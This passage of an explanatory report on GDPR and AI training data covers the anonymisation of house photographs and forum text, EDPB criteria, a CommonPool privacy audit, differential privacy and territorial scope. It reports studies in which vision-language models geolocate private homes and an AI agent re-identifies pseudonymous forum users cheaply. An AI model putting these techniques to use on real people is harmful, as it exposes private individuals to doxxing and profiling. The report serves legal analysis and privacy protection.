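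Rulings on property law are a separate matter from data protection, even when they concern the same photographs. Deutsche Welle's *One less hurdle* (2011) reports that in March 2011 Berlin's highest regional court rejected a woman's claim that Street View would violate her property and privacy rights. Google's cameras, at three metres, were high enough to photograph over her two-metre hedge, but they took their pictures from the street. Under German property law, someone who enters private land to photograph a building can infringe the owner's rights in a way that someone photographing it from the road does not. That distinction does not carry over to data protection, because a picture taken lawfully from the pavement can still relate to an identifiable resident.

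Thomas Hoeren, a law professor at the University of Münster, told Deutsche Welle that the Berlin courts had not considered the real danger of Street View. He worried that others, such as building insurers, would use the pictures to build profiles of people.

### Locating a photograph from what it shows

The German authorities put most weight on coordinates and addresses, but deleting these solves the problem only if nobody can recover the location from the picture itself. In 2009 Caspar assumed that a stranger would have to go and look. Vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in text, have made that assumption much weaker.

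For *Doxing via the Lens* (2025), Luo, Lu and colleagues took 500 iPhone photographs in six parts of California, including residential neighbourhoods. They wanted to imitate what people post on social media, and staged more than 100 scenes. They asked 13 models where each picture was taken, without giving them the location data stored in the files. For comparison, they gave the same task to 268 non-experts recruited online, who could search the internet. They counted an answer as precise if it fell within 564 metres of the right spot, the distance California's privacy law uses to define precise geolocation.

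The table gives results for the non-experts and four of the models, with one guess per photograph. The median error covers only the photographs for which a model gave a usable address, while the share within 564 metres covers all the photographs.

| Who guessed | Usable answers | Within 564 metres | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 99.1% | 6.0% | 37.2 km |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5% | 19.7% | 4.6 km |
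| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 17.4% | 4.4 km |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8% | 7.5% | 30.9 km |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 6.0% | 0.4 km |

GPT-4o gave a usable address for only about one photograph in eight, but those answers were often very close. Its overall score was low partly because it seldom answered. With three guesses instead of one, GPT-5 got within 564 metres for 22.0% of the photographs.

A circle with a radius of 564 metres covers about one square kilometre, which in a city can contain thousands of homes, so these figures do not mean that the best models identified a fifth of the households. Luo and colleagues also chose some scenes because they contained house numbers, number plates or other useful clues, so ordinary pictures may be harder to locate. With one guess, the models gave precise answers about 11 percentage points less often for private homes with nobody in the picture, which matter most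 here, than for people photographed away from home.

Results might differ in Europe. *VeilLens* (November 2026), a paper on protecting images against such inferences, includes a test on 500 dashboard-camera images from 18 European cities. It measures errors at distances from 500 metres to 100 kilometres but treats any guess within 10 kilometres as a privacy failure. That threshold is sensible for someone who wants to hide which city they are in, but it is too loose for the GDPR, since knowing that a house is somewhere in Lyon does not distinguish its residents from anyone else in the city.

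A model's guess about where a photograph was taken usually only narrows the search area. Someone still has to pick out the building and connect it with a person. The EDPB's draft test covers the likelihood of the whole process, whoever carries out each step.

Several features of that test count against the builder. It considers the effort needed to identify someone, and asking a public model a question takes seconds and needs no special skill. It must also account for foreseeable technology. The best models in this experiment date from 2025, and Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, had already found that a related ability improves as models become more capable in general. The risk must also be insignificant for every person. In a set of 100,000 house fronts, a method that leads to the right household once in 1,000 attempts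 would still expose 100 households.

A small dataset on a secure system may still be anonymous for the few people with access. Blurring the obvious clues in a published dataset may not make it anonymous, because the models tested by Luo and colleagues could use other clues, such as architectural style and vegetation.

### What a home reveals about its residents

Whether someone can locate a house affects whether they can identify its residents. Other experiments test what a picture of the house reveals about the residents, which affects whether the picture relates to them under the GDPR.

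Tömekçe and colleagues found that vision-language models could infer personal attributes of an image's owner from clues other than a depiction of a person. They tested the models on images that people had labelled with these attributes, and the more capable models were more accurate. More recently, the literature review in *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) lists location, demographics, socioeconomic status and lifestyle among the things that models have inferred from seemingly innocuous images. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) introduced a benchmark of several thousand photographs and a system that analyses a person's pictures together, which made its inferences more accurate. Property listings are an obvious source of related pictures, since they often show every room of a home.

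An inference about a person is personal data only if that person can be identified. If a model infers from a photograph of a kitchen that a retired couple probably lives there, the inference is not personal data as long as nobody can realistically find out which kitchen it is. It becomes personal data once the address is attached, because neighbours could then name the couple. Even an incorrect inference can be personal data, since the GDPR's accuracy principle would be pointless if wrong information about someone did not count.

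*Google Street View image of a house predicts car accident risk* (Kita and Kidziński, 2019) examined almost exactly the use by insurers that Hoeren had warned about eight years earlier. Kita and Kidziński looked up the addresses of 20,000 of an insurance company's clients on Street View and recorded features of each house, such as its age, type and condition. Adding these features to the insurer's risk model substantially improved its predictions of car accidents. Kita and Kidziński point out that an insurer could use the information to charge clients different prices.

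The experiment shows that the legal answer depends little on the picture itself. On Street View, the photograph is part of a virtual street, and Ireland's regulator can plausibly argue that nobody is using it to learn about the resident. When the insurer uses the same photograph, it relates to the client by purpose, because the insurer wants to assess the client's risk, and by effect, because the client may pay more. The client is also clearly identifiable, since the insurer began with its own clients' addresses. A rule that street views of property are never personal data cannot account for this difference.

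Combining many pictures into statistics can reverse the result. *Fine-Grained Car Detection for Visual Census Estimation* (2017) predicts the income levels and demographic make-up of neighbourhoods from the cars in 50 million Street View images of 200 American cities. A picture of a car outside a house may be personal data, but a neighbourhood's average income usually is not. The EDPB's test is whether a conclusion about someone depends on that person's own data. If leaving out their record would not change the conclusion, it comes from knowledge about the population at large.

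A photograph of a room usually discloses far more about the residents than one of the building's exterior, including sensitive matters such as illness or religion. Hamburg cited possible views into living areas as one reason for blurring. Austria's authority similarly required Google in 2011 to blur fenced gardens and courtyards that a pedestrian could not see, according to the law firm Hunton. But fewer people can recognise a stranger's bedroom than a house they walk past every day, so a photograph of an interior may relate closely to its residents and still be anonymous for a holder who has no way of finding out whose home it is.

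### Likely answers for common pictures

The table applies these points to six common cases. In each case, no person, name or other identifying detail is visible unless the row lists one, and living people own or occupy the home. The answers are predictions, because none of the CJEU judgments on identifiability discussed earlier concerned a photograph of a building.

| Case | Personal data? | Main reason |
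|---|---|---|
| House front without location | Depends on the holder | It may be anonymous in a closed dataset if the holder has no source link and no realistic way to find the house. Open publication is much riskier, because neighbours may recognise it and models may help strangers locate it. |
| House front with address | Usually yes | The address leads to the residents or owner, as in the Cologne case. Ireland's regulator would disagree for ordinary street views. |
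| House front with coordinates | Usually yes, if they point to one building | Exact coordinates lead to the address. Coordinates that only indicate a district leave the picture close to the case without a location. |
| Room interior | Yes, if someone can realistically trace the home | The contents describe the residents, so the answer depends mainly on locations, source links and recognisable details. |
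| Listing tied to a seller | Yes, if the seller is a living person | The price, pictures and condition of the home describe a named person's property and finances. |
| Area statistics | Usually no | Averages over many homes do not single anyone out. The answer can change if an area contains very few homes or if someone can work out one household's figures. |

Whether a photograph of a home is personal data can depend on the type of building. The address of a detached house normally leads to one household, while the address of a block of forty flats leads to forty, and a photograph of the block's front reveals little about any one of them. A new house that a construction company has never sold or let has no resident, and information about the company as such is not personal data. Photographs without a location are also rarer than they seem, because a scraper that keeps each picture's web address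 can return to the listing, which may give the street and the price.

Each photograph in the house-photo dataset has a location. If the locations point to single buildings, most of the 200,000 European pictures belong in the "usually yes" rows, including many interiors that would be anonymous on their own. The dates make identification easier because they indicate which resident lived there at the time. Pictures from property listings may also be traceable to a named seller.

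The company's best counterargument is that it uses the photographs to learn how the look of a home relates to its value and condition in general, and makes no decision about the people whose homes are in the training set. On the Irish view, that might be enough for the pictures of house fronts. But Hamburg's regulator required blurring because of details such as a home's condition, and the company records the condition of individual homes whose locations are known. A company that sells to German lenders would be unwise to rely on the Irish view.

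Lenders cannot make this argument about the pictures they feed into the finished model. A lender that uploads a photograph of an applicant's house knows who the applicant is and uses the estimate to decide on a loan. The photograph relates to the applicant for the same reason a valuation relates to the owner in the EDPB's tax example.

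## Testing whether people can still be identified, and removing what identifies them

Data are anonymous if the chance of identifying anyone from them is insignificant. Because this standard does not specify what a builder should check, the EDPB proposes a procedure in its draft guidelines on anonymisation. The builder maps the data, applies three technical criteria, and looks more closely at any that the data fail. The data count as anonymous if they meet all three criteria. They may still be anonymous if they fail one, but the builder has to explain why.

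### Mapping the data and choosing an approach

To map a dataset, the builder lists what it contains and what other information could help to identify the people in it, including information that other parties hold or could realistically get. This is often enough to show whether the data is anonymous. A file with names, email addresses or phone numbers is clearly not anonymous, and neither is a file of codes that someone can easily turn back into identifiers. For photographs, the map has to cover each file's metadata as well as the picture, because cameras often record the time and place.

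If mapping is inconclusive, the builder can complete the test in either of two ways. Under the simplified approach, it ignores differences between the parties who might get the data and assumes that someone will use any existing technique for identifying people. Under the contextual approach, it assesses separately what each party could realistically do.

A builder using the contextual approach may wrongly conclude that data are anonymous because it has overlooked something a recipient has, such as a leaked customer file. The EDPB recommends safety margins for this reason. A builder using the simplified approach may treat data as personal even though no actual recipient could identify anyone. The builder may then lose a useful dataset, but this mistake exposes nobody. The simplified approach also does not change the law, so a complainant cannot use it to prove that a company is handling personal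 data.

A builder can combine the simplified and contextual approaches. In one of the EDPB's examples, the holder of a medical dataset starts with the simplified approach and finds that the demographic details would not identify anyone on their own, but could if combined with certain other medical information. The holder then switches to the contextual approach and checks who could get that information.

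Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) recommends that organisations start with the simplified approach if they handle sensitive information or cannot tell what recipients can do. Lewis Silkin's *Schrödinger's data* (2026) recommends it for low-risk data too, because it avoids a complicated analysis. On that advice, the contextual approach is mainly for a builder who knows its recipients and has a lot to gain from showing that the data are anonymous in their hands. Lewis Silkin notes that the British regulator, the ICO, instead tests data against an imagined "motivated intruder", a determined person with access to public resources.

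### The three criteria

The criteria are No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. All three appeared in a 2014 opinion by the EDPB's predecessor, which called the first "No Singling Out", according to McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*.

Data meet the No Record Isolation criterion if they contain no combination of attributes that is unique to one individual. A record means everything in the dataset that the holder knows to relate to the same individual, so it can consist of several rows of a table or several photographs of one face. Larger records are more likely to be unique. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* (2026) describes the EDPB's example of a dataset of five patient records containing sex, date of birth, postcode and diagnosis, which fails the criterion because no two records match.

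Data fail the No Linkage criterion if someone can match a record to one in another dataset that relates, in Stephenson Harwood's words, "with certainty or high likelihood" to the same individual. In another example from PPC Land, a board game shop deletes its customers' names and contact details from its sales records. The records still fail if someone can match them to lists that some customers post on a public website of the games they own. Data are more likely to pass if nobody has recorded the same information elsewhere. The EDPB's examples are answers to an opinion survey without demographic details, and measurements of a bodily state that changes over time.

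Data fail the No Inference criterion if someone can draw a conclusion from them that is specific and meaningful. A conclusion is specific if it relates to one identifiable person. It is meaningful if using it could affect that person's rights and interests, and if it depends on the dataset and not just on general knowledge or facts about the population.

The EDPB uses salaries to show how a total can reveal information about one person. A company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 a year between them. Its internal reports show that it employs six engineers, and that five of them form a team whose salaries come to €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth engineer earns €70,000, although neither contains an individual salary. The published total is therefore not anonymous to anyone who can see the internal reports, which means everyone if those reports are public.

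Sometimes no subtraction is necessary. If a whole team answers a survey about the company's culture and nobody gives a score above 3 out of 5, the manager learns that every member of the team is critical. Finding out that someone is in a dataset can also reveal something about them. For example, if the dataset covers only members of a rowing club, it reveals that the person belongs to the club.

A dataset can reveal general patterns and still pass the test. Suppose a bank finds in its old loan records that people with certain characteristics often default, and applies this pattern to a new applicant. The conclusion affects her, but the old records contain no data about her, so they could still be anonymous.

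### When the data fail a criterion

A unique record does not identify anyone unless someone can connect it with a person. PPC Land describes the EDPB's example of a cinema survey with thirty free-text questions. Almost every set of answers is unique, so the survey fails No Record Isolation. It can still be anonymous because nothing in the answers leads back to a particular person. If someone can link the data to another dataset, the builder has to combine the two and apply the three criteria again. The data are personal if the combination identifies someone.

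A conclusion must also be reliable enough for someone to act on. The EDPB considers a case in which someone tries to infer the salaries of all employees in a large organisation. The method works for only one employee, and there is no way to tell which one. The data do not fail No Inference, because nobody could use the result to treat that employee differently.

In the EDPB's longest example, whether patients can be identified depends on who is likely to obtain the data and what they know. A research institute holds a table of diagnoses with each patient's sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. Someone who knew those details about a patient, and knew that the patient was in the table, could link the patient to a diagnosis. The institute has strong security but assumes that the table may leak. It still concludes that the people who know who took part, such as close friends and family,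 are extremely unlikely to receive the leaked table, so nobody likely to get it could make the link. The same argument would fail if the institute published the table, because the patients' relatives could download it.

### How quickly records become unique

Someone building a dataset can estimate in advance how many records will be unique. Suppose the dataset describes n houses and its columns allow m combinations of attributes. If each house is equally likely to have any combination, independently of the others, any two houses have a 1/m chance of sharing one. The chance that no other house shares a given house's combination is (1 − 1/m)^(n−1), which is close to e^(−n/m) when m is large.

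Three attributes with ten possible values each, such as roof type, age band and wall colour, give 1,000 combinations. In a dataset of 10,000 houses, the chance that a given house is alone in its combination is e^(−10), or about 0.005%. Two more attributes with ten values each raise the number of combinations to 100,000 and the chance to e^(−0.1), or about 90%, which makes roughly 9,000 of the houses unique. Even with only three attributes, there is about a 36% chance that at least one house is alone in its combination.

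Real houses are less evenly spread. A developer may build forty identical houses in a row, and old houses tend to have old-fashioned roofs, so some combinations contain many houses and others none. If a type of house makes up a share p of all houses, the chance that a house of that type is the only one in a table of n houses is about e^(−np). For a type that accounts for one house in 10,000, this is 37% when n is 10,000, even if the table has only three columns. The average therefore understates the risk to the most exposed households, and the data must be anonymous for them too.

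The formula describes uniqueness within the dataset, but a house that is unique among 10,000 may match hundreds of others elsewhere. Uniqueness in the whole population is more dangerous because the person searching does not need to know who is in the dataset. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites two well-known results of this kind. Sweeney found that postcode, date of birth and sex were enough to single out 87% of the US population, and de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points in space and time singled out 95% of the people in mobile phone data.

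For a hypothetical postal district of 8,000 people, the formula gives a figure similar to Sweeney's. With 365 birthdays, 80 birth years and two sexes, there are 58,400 combinations, and e^(−8,000/58,400) is about 87%.

### What an audit found in a real training set

Web-scale datasets are too large to inspect item by item, so auditors have to take a sample. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audits a sample of DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion images with captions. Its curators assembled it in 2023 from snapshots of the web taken between 2014 and 2022. They released links to the images, not the images themselves, so each user scrapes them again.

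In April 2025 Hong and colleagues downloaded the smallest official version of the dataset, a random sample of 12.8 million items, or 0.1% of the full dataset. About a fifth of the links no longer worked. They used software to read text in the pictures, then searched that text and the captions for keywords and likely personal details. Because the software made many mistakes, they checked the flagged items by hand and counted only those they could confirm.

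The auditors searched for CVs by keyword and found 3,634 images that they could download. Of these, 805 were legible and did not look fake. The auditors counted a CV only if they could match at least three details, such as a job title, a city and a graduation year, to a public profile or news article under the same name, and 168 CVs met this test.

| What they counted | Found in the sample | Estimate for all 12.8 billion items |
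|---|---|---|
| CVs of people with a public online presence | 168 in 12.8 million items | 136,000 to 200,000 |
| Images with human faces that the standard blurring missed | 854 in 100,000 items | 100 to 119 million |
| Images whose files contain a precise location | 28.6% of 5,000 rechecked, out of 102,000 with a location tag | About 29 million at the same rate |

The first two estimates are the auditors' own, with 95% confidence intervals. The third is simply scaled up from their sample. About 6% of the images with a precise location also had someone's full name in the file.

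The sample also contained images of credit cards, passports, driving licences and children's birth certificates. Hong and colleagues regard their totals as minimums, since they analysed only English text and their tools missed some material. CommonPool is a single dataset, and a builder who collects more selectively might gather much less personal data. But CommonPool's curators had tried to protect privacy, and they warned in the documentation that it very probably contained sensitive data. People had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions 2.2 million times.

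A person found their medical records in LAION-5B, CommonPool's predecessor, and asked for their removal. A LAION author replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, because the curators were "not hosting any of these images". This would be a weak answer under the GDPR, since collecting and organising personal data also count as processing.

### Re-identifying the authors of pseudonymous text

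Many training sets contain forum posts written under pseudonyms. Identifying an author used to take a skilled investigator hours, which protected most people in practice. Lermen and colleagues tested whether large language models have removed that protection.

The researchers began with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so their identities were known. A language model summarised each person's posts and removed names, account names and web addresses. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, and usually gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

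The researchers also tried the agent on people who had not revealed who they were. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. The agent examined 33 of them. The researchers judged that it identified nine correctly and two wrongly, but they could not fully verify these matches.

In a larger experiment, Lermen and colleagues looked for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. They set the system's confidence threshold so that 99% of its answers would be right, and it gave no answer below that threshold. It found 45.1% of the people, while an older statistical method found 0.1%.

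The system matched far more users when it had more text to compare. In a test using Reddit discussions of films, the researchers split each user's posts between two profiles and asked the system to match them. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both profiles and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

These figures probably overstate the risk for the average forum user. People who link to their LinkedIn profiles care less about anonymity than most and may reveal more in their posts. Lermen and colleagues also cite a study by Nyffenegger and colleagues in which even the best language models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions.

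The experiments still undermine the argument that identifying people takes disproportionate effort. A few dollars per person is hardly disproportionate, and the EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the cost and time further. The users who wrote the most are especially easy to identify. Deleting the usernames alone is therefore unlikely to make a large collection of forum posts anonymous, at least if someone can still tell which posts came from the same user.

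### Removing identifying details

If a dataset is not anonymous, the builder must still minimise the personal data in it. In its draft guidelines on scraping, the EDPB says that this does not prohibit training on large volumes of data, but that the builder must decide before scraping which personal data it needs. It lists these measures:

- Before collection: consider synthetic data, define precise criteria, and map the data. Filter out unnecessary categories, such as bank transactions or locations. Exclude sites that typically contain sensitive data or data about minors, and sites that clearly oppose scraping.
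- During and after collection: filter out details with a recognisable format, such as phone numbers. Where feasible, replace real data with synthetic data, and anonymise or at least pseudonymise the rest.

The draft does not measure how well any of these work, but the CommonPool audit and the experiments on text give some indication.

**Excluding sources** is the only measure that prevents the builder from ever holding the data, but personal data often turn up on sites that seem harmless. Of the 168 CVs that Hong and colleagues confirmed, 134 came from three general-purpose image and document hosts. When they looked at about 500 websites classed as safe for children, they mainly found toys and cartoons. Children's passports and birth certificates often came from news articles and blogs instead, so excluding children's websites would have missed many of them.

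Whether a scraper respects a site's refusal also depends on when and how it checks for one. Many sites began to restrict AI scraping in 2023, after CommonPool's snapshots were taken. The tool that downloads CommonPool's images obeys refusals attached to individual images but ignores robots.txt files, which apply to a whole site.

**Removing names and numbers.** Software can find a phone number by its format, but it cannot recognise every sentence that reveals who someone is. The tool in the CommonPool audit also mistook random strings of digits for identity or account numbers. A stricter filter would leave less personal data behind but remove more harmless text. People can still be identified after a thorough clean-up. The agent identified two-thirds of the Hacker News users even though their profiles no longer contained names, account names or web addresses.

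**Blurring faces and number plates.** CommonPool's curators used a free face detector that found 90.5% of the faces in their tests, while a commercial alternative found 93.8%. The free detector also produced more false alarms, and about a quarter of the areas it marked were not faces. Most of the faces it missed in the audit were very small, but some were clear portraits.

Blurring faces seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Hong and colleagues report that the curators trained models with and without blurring and got similar results on their benchmarks. But the models trained on blurred images could still predict race and gender far better than chance, perhaps from clues outside the face or from faces the detector had missed. Anyone who downloads CommonPool can also switch the blurring off, and the list of areas to blur shows where the faces are. Blurring the images permanently before sharing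 them would protect people better.

A number plate can be traced to the vehicle's registered holder, so builders of street-level datasets have reason to blur plates as well as faces. A detector that works well on faces may still miss plates, so the builder should test detection of both on a sample of its own pictures.

**Making locations coarser.** Rounding coordinates to two decimal places puts a house somewhere in an area of roughly one square kilometre. That may hide it well in a city, but in the countryside the area may contain a single farm. It is safer to choose areas by the number of homes they contain than by their size. The builder must also delete the location tag inside each image file, because it can still reveal the exact location. Even then, a model may work out the location from the picture.

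**Pseudonymising.** For scraped text, the EDPB suggests replacing direct identifiers with placeholders during training. But if all of a person's posts get the same code, they still form one large record, and the film experiment shows how much easier large records are to match. A builder who does not need to know which posts belong together should delete the usernames without assigning codes. This helps, but someone may still be able to link an author's posts. When Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comments into two periods a year apart, their system matched a third of the users at 99% precision.

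**Using synthetic data.** A builder can train a generator on real records and use it to produce artificial ones with similar patterns. The EDPB recommends this in its scraping guidelines but warns in its anonymisation guidelines that synthetic data can fail No Inference if someone can use them to learn something new about a particular person. Rare records pose the greatest risk because the generator may reproduce them almost unchanged. The builder still needs a lawful basis for training the generator on personal data.

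Mapping is enough to show that the house-photo dataset is identifiable, because its locations and dates lead to particular homes. Deleting them would not make the photographs anonymous. Almost every picture of a room is unique, and anyone who finds the same picture in an online listing can link it to an address. Blurring would also miss some faces. If the European photographs showed 10,000 faces, a detector as good as CommonPool's would miss about 950. The company should still delete the locations and dates and blur the faces, because this reduces the harm that a leak could do. To obtain anonymous data, it would probably have to replace the photographs with a table of a few coarse features and delete the originals, but a model that learns from the look of a home can't be trained on such a table.

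### Differential privacy

The EDPB's test, which leaves out one person's record, is meant for cases where nobody can trace how a computer reached a conclusion about that person. The builder produces the supposedly anonymous data with and without the record, then checks whether the conclusion follows from both versions.

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and other computer scientists developed in 2006, turns a similar comparison into a mathematical guarantee. Let M be a procedure that takes a dataset and produces an output with some randomness, such as a statistic with noise added. M is ε-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's record, and for every set S of possible outputs:

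P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

P stands for probability. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any result. If ε is 0.1, including the record can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely. If ε is 1, the limit is about 2.7 times. If ε is 10, it is about 22,000 times, which gives hardly any protection.

In the salary example, suppose the company caps each salary at €100,000 for the calculation. To achieve an ε of 1, it could add random noise, typically around €100,000, to the engineers' total. Someone who subtracts the other five salaries would then learn little about the sixth engineer's €70,000. That much noise would leave a total of €550,000 of little use, but it would barely affect the total for a company with 10,000 engineers. Differential privacy therefore works best for facts about large groups. Each further figure the company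 publishes about the same people weakens the protection, because the values of ε add up.

Differential privacy gives a broader guarantee than the EDPB's comparison of one conclusion about one person, because it covers every person and every possible output at once. Deciding what value of ε makes the likelihood of identification insignificant is still a legal judgement, since the GDPR does not specify one.

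Lermen and colleagues argue that differential privacy and k-anonymity do not account for attacks like theirs because both were designed for structured databases. The criticism fits k-anonymity well, since this older standard requires at least k people to share each combination of attributes, and free text has no fixed list of attributes to compare. It is less convincing for differential privacy, whose guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows and whatever tools they use. But that guarantee covers only the output of a differentially private procedure, not forum posts or photographs in their original form.

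A builder can apply differential privacy to statistics, to synthetic data or to the training of a model, but the original files remain personal data for as long as the builder keeps them. The builder must also decide what counts as one person's record. In a set of street photographs, a woman may appear at her own window, in front of a neighbour's house and in the background of a third picture. To create D′, the dataset without her, the builder would have to remove all three pictures, and it may not know that they show the same woman.

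## When the GDPR reaches developers outside the EU

Article 3 defines the GDPR's territorial scope, and a dataset containing personal data can fall outside it if its builder is outside the EU. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR* (2019) stress that the article applies to particular processing, not to a company as a whole. An American developer may therefore have to follow the GDPR when it handles its European users' accounts, but not when it trains a model.

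The article poses two main questions. Does the processing take place in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU? If so, the GDPR applies wherever the servers and the data subjects are. If not, does it concern people in the EU, and does it relate to offering them goods or services or to monitoring their behaviour there? Either link is enough. (A third rule covers embassies and similar places, and rarely matters to developers.)

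### An establishment in the EU

The CJEU has read "establishment" broadly. In *Google Spain* (2014), a Spanish man wanted Google to remove search results about an old debt. Google Inc. ran the search engine from the United States, and its Spanish subsidiary only sold advertising. The CJEU held that EU law applied to the search engine anyway, because the advertising made it profitable and the two activities were inextricably linked.

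*Weltimmo* (2015) concerned a company registered in Slovakia whose websites advertised properties in Hungary. The company had a representative, a bank account and a letter box in Hungary. The CJEU held that a company has an establishment wherever it carries out any real and effective activity, even a minimal one, through stable arrangements. The dispute was about which member state's law applied, but the EDPB uses the same test for companies from outside the EU. For an online business, one employee or agent in the EU may be enough.

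A connection to the EU does not always bring a company under the GDPR. In *Verein für Konsumenteninformation v Amazon* (2016), the CJEU held that a company does not have an establishment in a country merely because people there can open its website. Having an employee in the EU is not enough to bring a company's processing under the GDPR if the processing is unrelated to that employee's work. Hiring a contractor in the EU is not enough either. If a Mexican retailer with only Mexican customers hires a Spanish firm to process their data, the Spanish firm has a processor's duties under the GDPR, but the retailer has no duties under it.

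A developer that trains a model in California and sells it through a Paris office is in a similar position to Google in the 2014 Google Spain case. The EDPB warns that some commercial activity is too far removed from the processing to bring it under the GDPR. The developer could argue that its sales work is unrelated to strangers' scraped forum posts, but the people in Google's index were mostly strangers to the company too. The argument is stronger if the developer finished training and deleted the data before it opened the office, because there was no establishment at the time whose activities the training could serve.

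A dataset can also enter the GDPR's scope when someone buys it, because the buyer is responsible for its own use of the data. A Dutch developer that trains on an American dataset must therefore comply, even if the GDPR never applied to the American company that built it.

### Offering services or monitoring behaviour

When a company has no establishment in the EU, Article 3(2) protects people who are in the EU, whatever their nationality. It covers an American student in Berlin but not a German citizen in Chicago. In an example from the EDPB, the GDPR does not apply to a bank that operates only in Taiwan, even though some of its customers are German citizens living there.

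The person must be in the EU when the company makes the offer or monitors their behaviour. The company must also intend to offer its service to people there. An Australian news service for Australian subscribers stays outside the GDPR when one of them reads it on holiday in Germany. A Turkish website that sells photo albums is covered because it is in French, Dutch and German as well as English, accepts euros, and delivers only to a handful of EU countries. Other signs of intent are advertising in a member state, a local telephone number and a domain name such as ".de".

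A chatbot that takes subscriptions in euros and advertises in France offers a service to people in the EU, so the GDPR applies to its handling of their accounts and conversations. That offer does not settle whether the GDPR also applies to the developer's earlier scraping of web pages, because most of the people whose pages it scraped may never use the chatbot.

### A model trained abroad and offered in the EU later

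Suppose a Texan developer with no European office trains a language model on scraped web pages, including posts by people in the EU. A year later, it launches the model in the EU. Does the launch make the GDPR apply to the earlier training?

The argument that the GDPR covers training abroad for a model offered in the EU rests on the words "related to" in Article 3(2). The EDPB requires a connection between the processing and the offer, and few connections seem closer than training the model being offered. If training did not count, a developer could do all of it abroad and then compete with European firms that had to follow the GDPR from the time they began collecting data, an advantage that Article 3 is partly meant to prevent.

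The developer can also argue from the text. Article 3(2)(a) refers to offering goods or services to "such data subjects", which suggests that the people in the data and the people receiving the offer must be the same. In *Soriano v Forensic News* (2021), a case in the English Court of Appeal about an American news site, Lord Justice Warby acknowledged that reading. He nevertheless proceeded on the basis that they could be different people, because nobody had argued otherwise. His remarks are therefore weak support for that view, although *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated*, a later British judgment, quotes them with approval.

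The developer's other argument is that it made no offer during the training, and the EDPB looks at where people are when the company makes its offer. The EDPB also excludes services that reach people in the EU only incidentally.

The developer's plans at the time of training probably matter most. If it was already preparing a European launch, the training was a step towards the offer, and a court would have little reason to separate the two. If it trained the model for Americans and thought of Europe only afterwards, it has a reasonable argument that the original training was outside the GDPR. That argument does not cover new processing after the launch, such as still storing the scraped pages and using them to improve the product it sells in Europe, which has a much clearer link to the offer.

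No CJEU judgment settles whether the GDPR applies to developers outside the EU that train models on Europeans' data, and the EDPB's draft guidelines on scraping do not discuss Article 3 at all. Regulators have already acted as though it does. On 30 March 2023 Italy's authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI, which then had a representative in the EU but no establishment there, to stop processing Italian users' data. One of the Garante's grounds was that OpenAI had no legal basis for the mass collection of data to train the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI suspended the service in Italy and restored it about a month later, after adding, among other things, a way for Europeans, including those who did not use ChatGPT, to object to training on their data. This shows how one regulator reads the GDPR and what a company will do to stay in a market, but OpenAI's concession does not set a legal precedent.

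### Whether mass scraping is monitoring

If scraping itself counts as monitoring, the developer's later plans don't affect whether the GDPR applies. The EDPB says that not all online collection or analysis of data about people in the EU is monitoring. It considers why the controller wants the data, and especially whether the controller will then analyse people's behaviour or profile them. Its examples of monitoring include behavioural advertising, CCTV and tracking shoppers through their phones' Wi-Fi.

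The fullest judicial discussion comes from the United Kingdom, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Clearview AI, an American company, scrapes photographs of faces from the web. The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), a summary of the ruling, describes a database of tens of billions of images. Clearview sells the service to clients in national security and law enforcement, who upload a picture of someone and receive similar faces and related data.

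In May 2022 the Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice. A lower tribunal decided in 2023 that he had no power to do so. It accepted that Clearview's processing related to monitoring by its clients, but held that work for foreign law enforcement and security bodies fell outside the law's scope. On 6 October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision.

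In *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated*, the tribunal concluded that monitoring includes automated collection, sorting and storage "with a view to potential subsequent use" of profiling techniques, including by another controller. Clearview had argued that collecting and sorting data is not monitoring until someone examines the data. The tribunal compared Clearview's database to a camera left running in a hotel lobby, which monitors people even if nobody watches the recording, because the hotel has made it possible to watch. The tribunal also held that a company's processing can fall within Article 3(2)(b) if it relates to monitoring that someone else carries out.

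Clearview's barrister conceded that the company would be in "grave difficulty" if the ordinary meaning of the words decided the matter. She mainly argued that courts should read laws with effects abroad as narrowly as possible. The judges replied that Article 3(2)(b) expressly applies abroad, so a strained reading would defeat its purpose.

Ordinary training of a language model on scraped text is probably not monitoring. Like Clearview, the developer sweeps the web indiscriminately and picks up details of people's jobs, families and opinions. But Clearview arranges its material by person so that clients can look people up, whereas the developer mixes everyone's pages together to train a model on how language works. A regulator could reply that people can use the finished model for profiling, as the experiments on re-identifying forum users show, and that the tribunal required only a view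 to *potential* use. That would stretch the ruling a long way, because nearly any large collection of web pages would then count as monitoring, a result the EDPB rejects.

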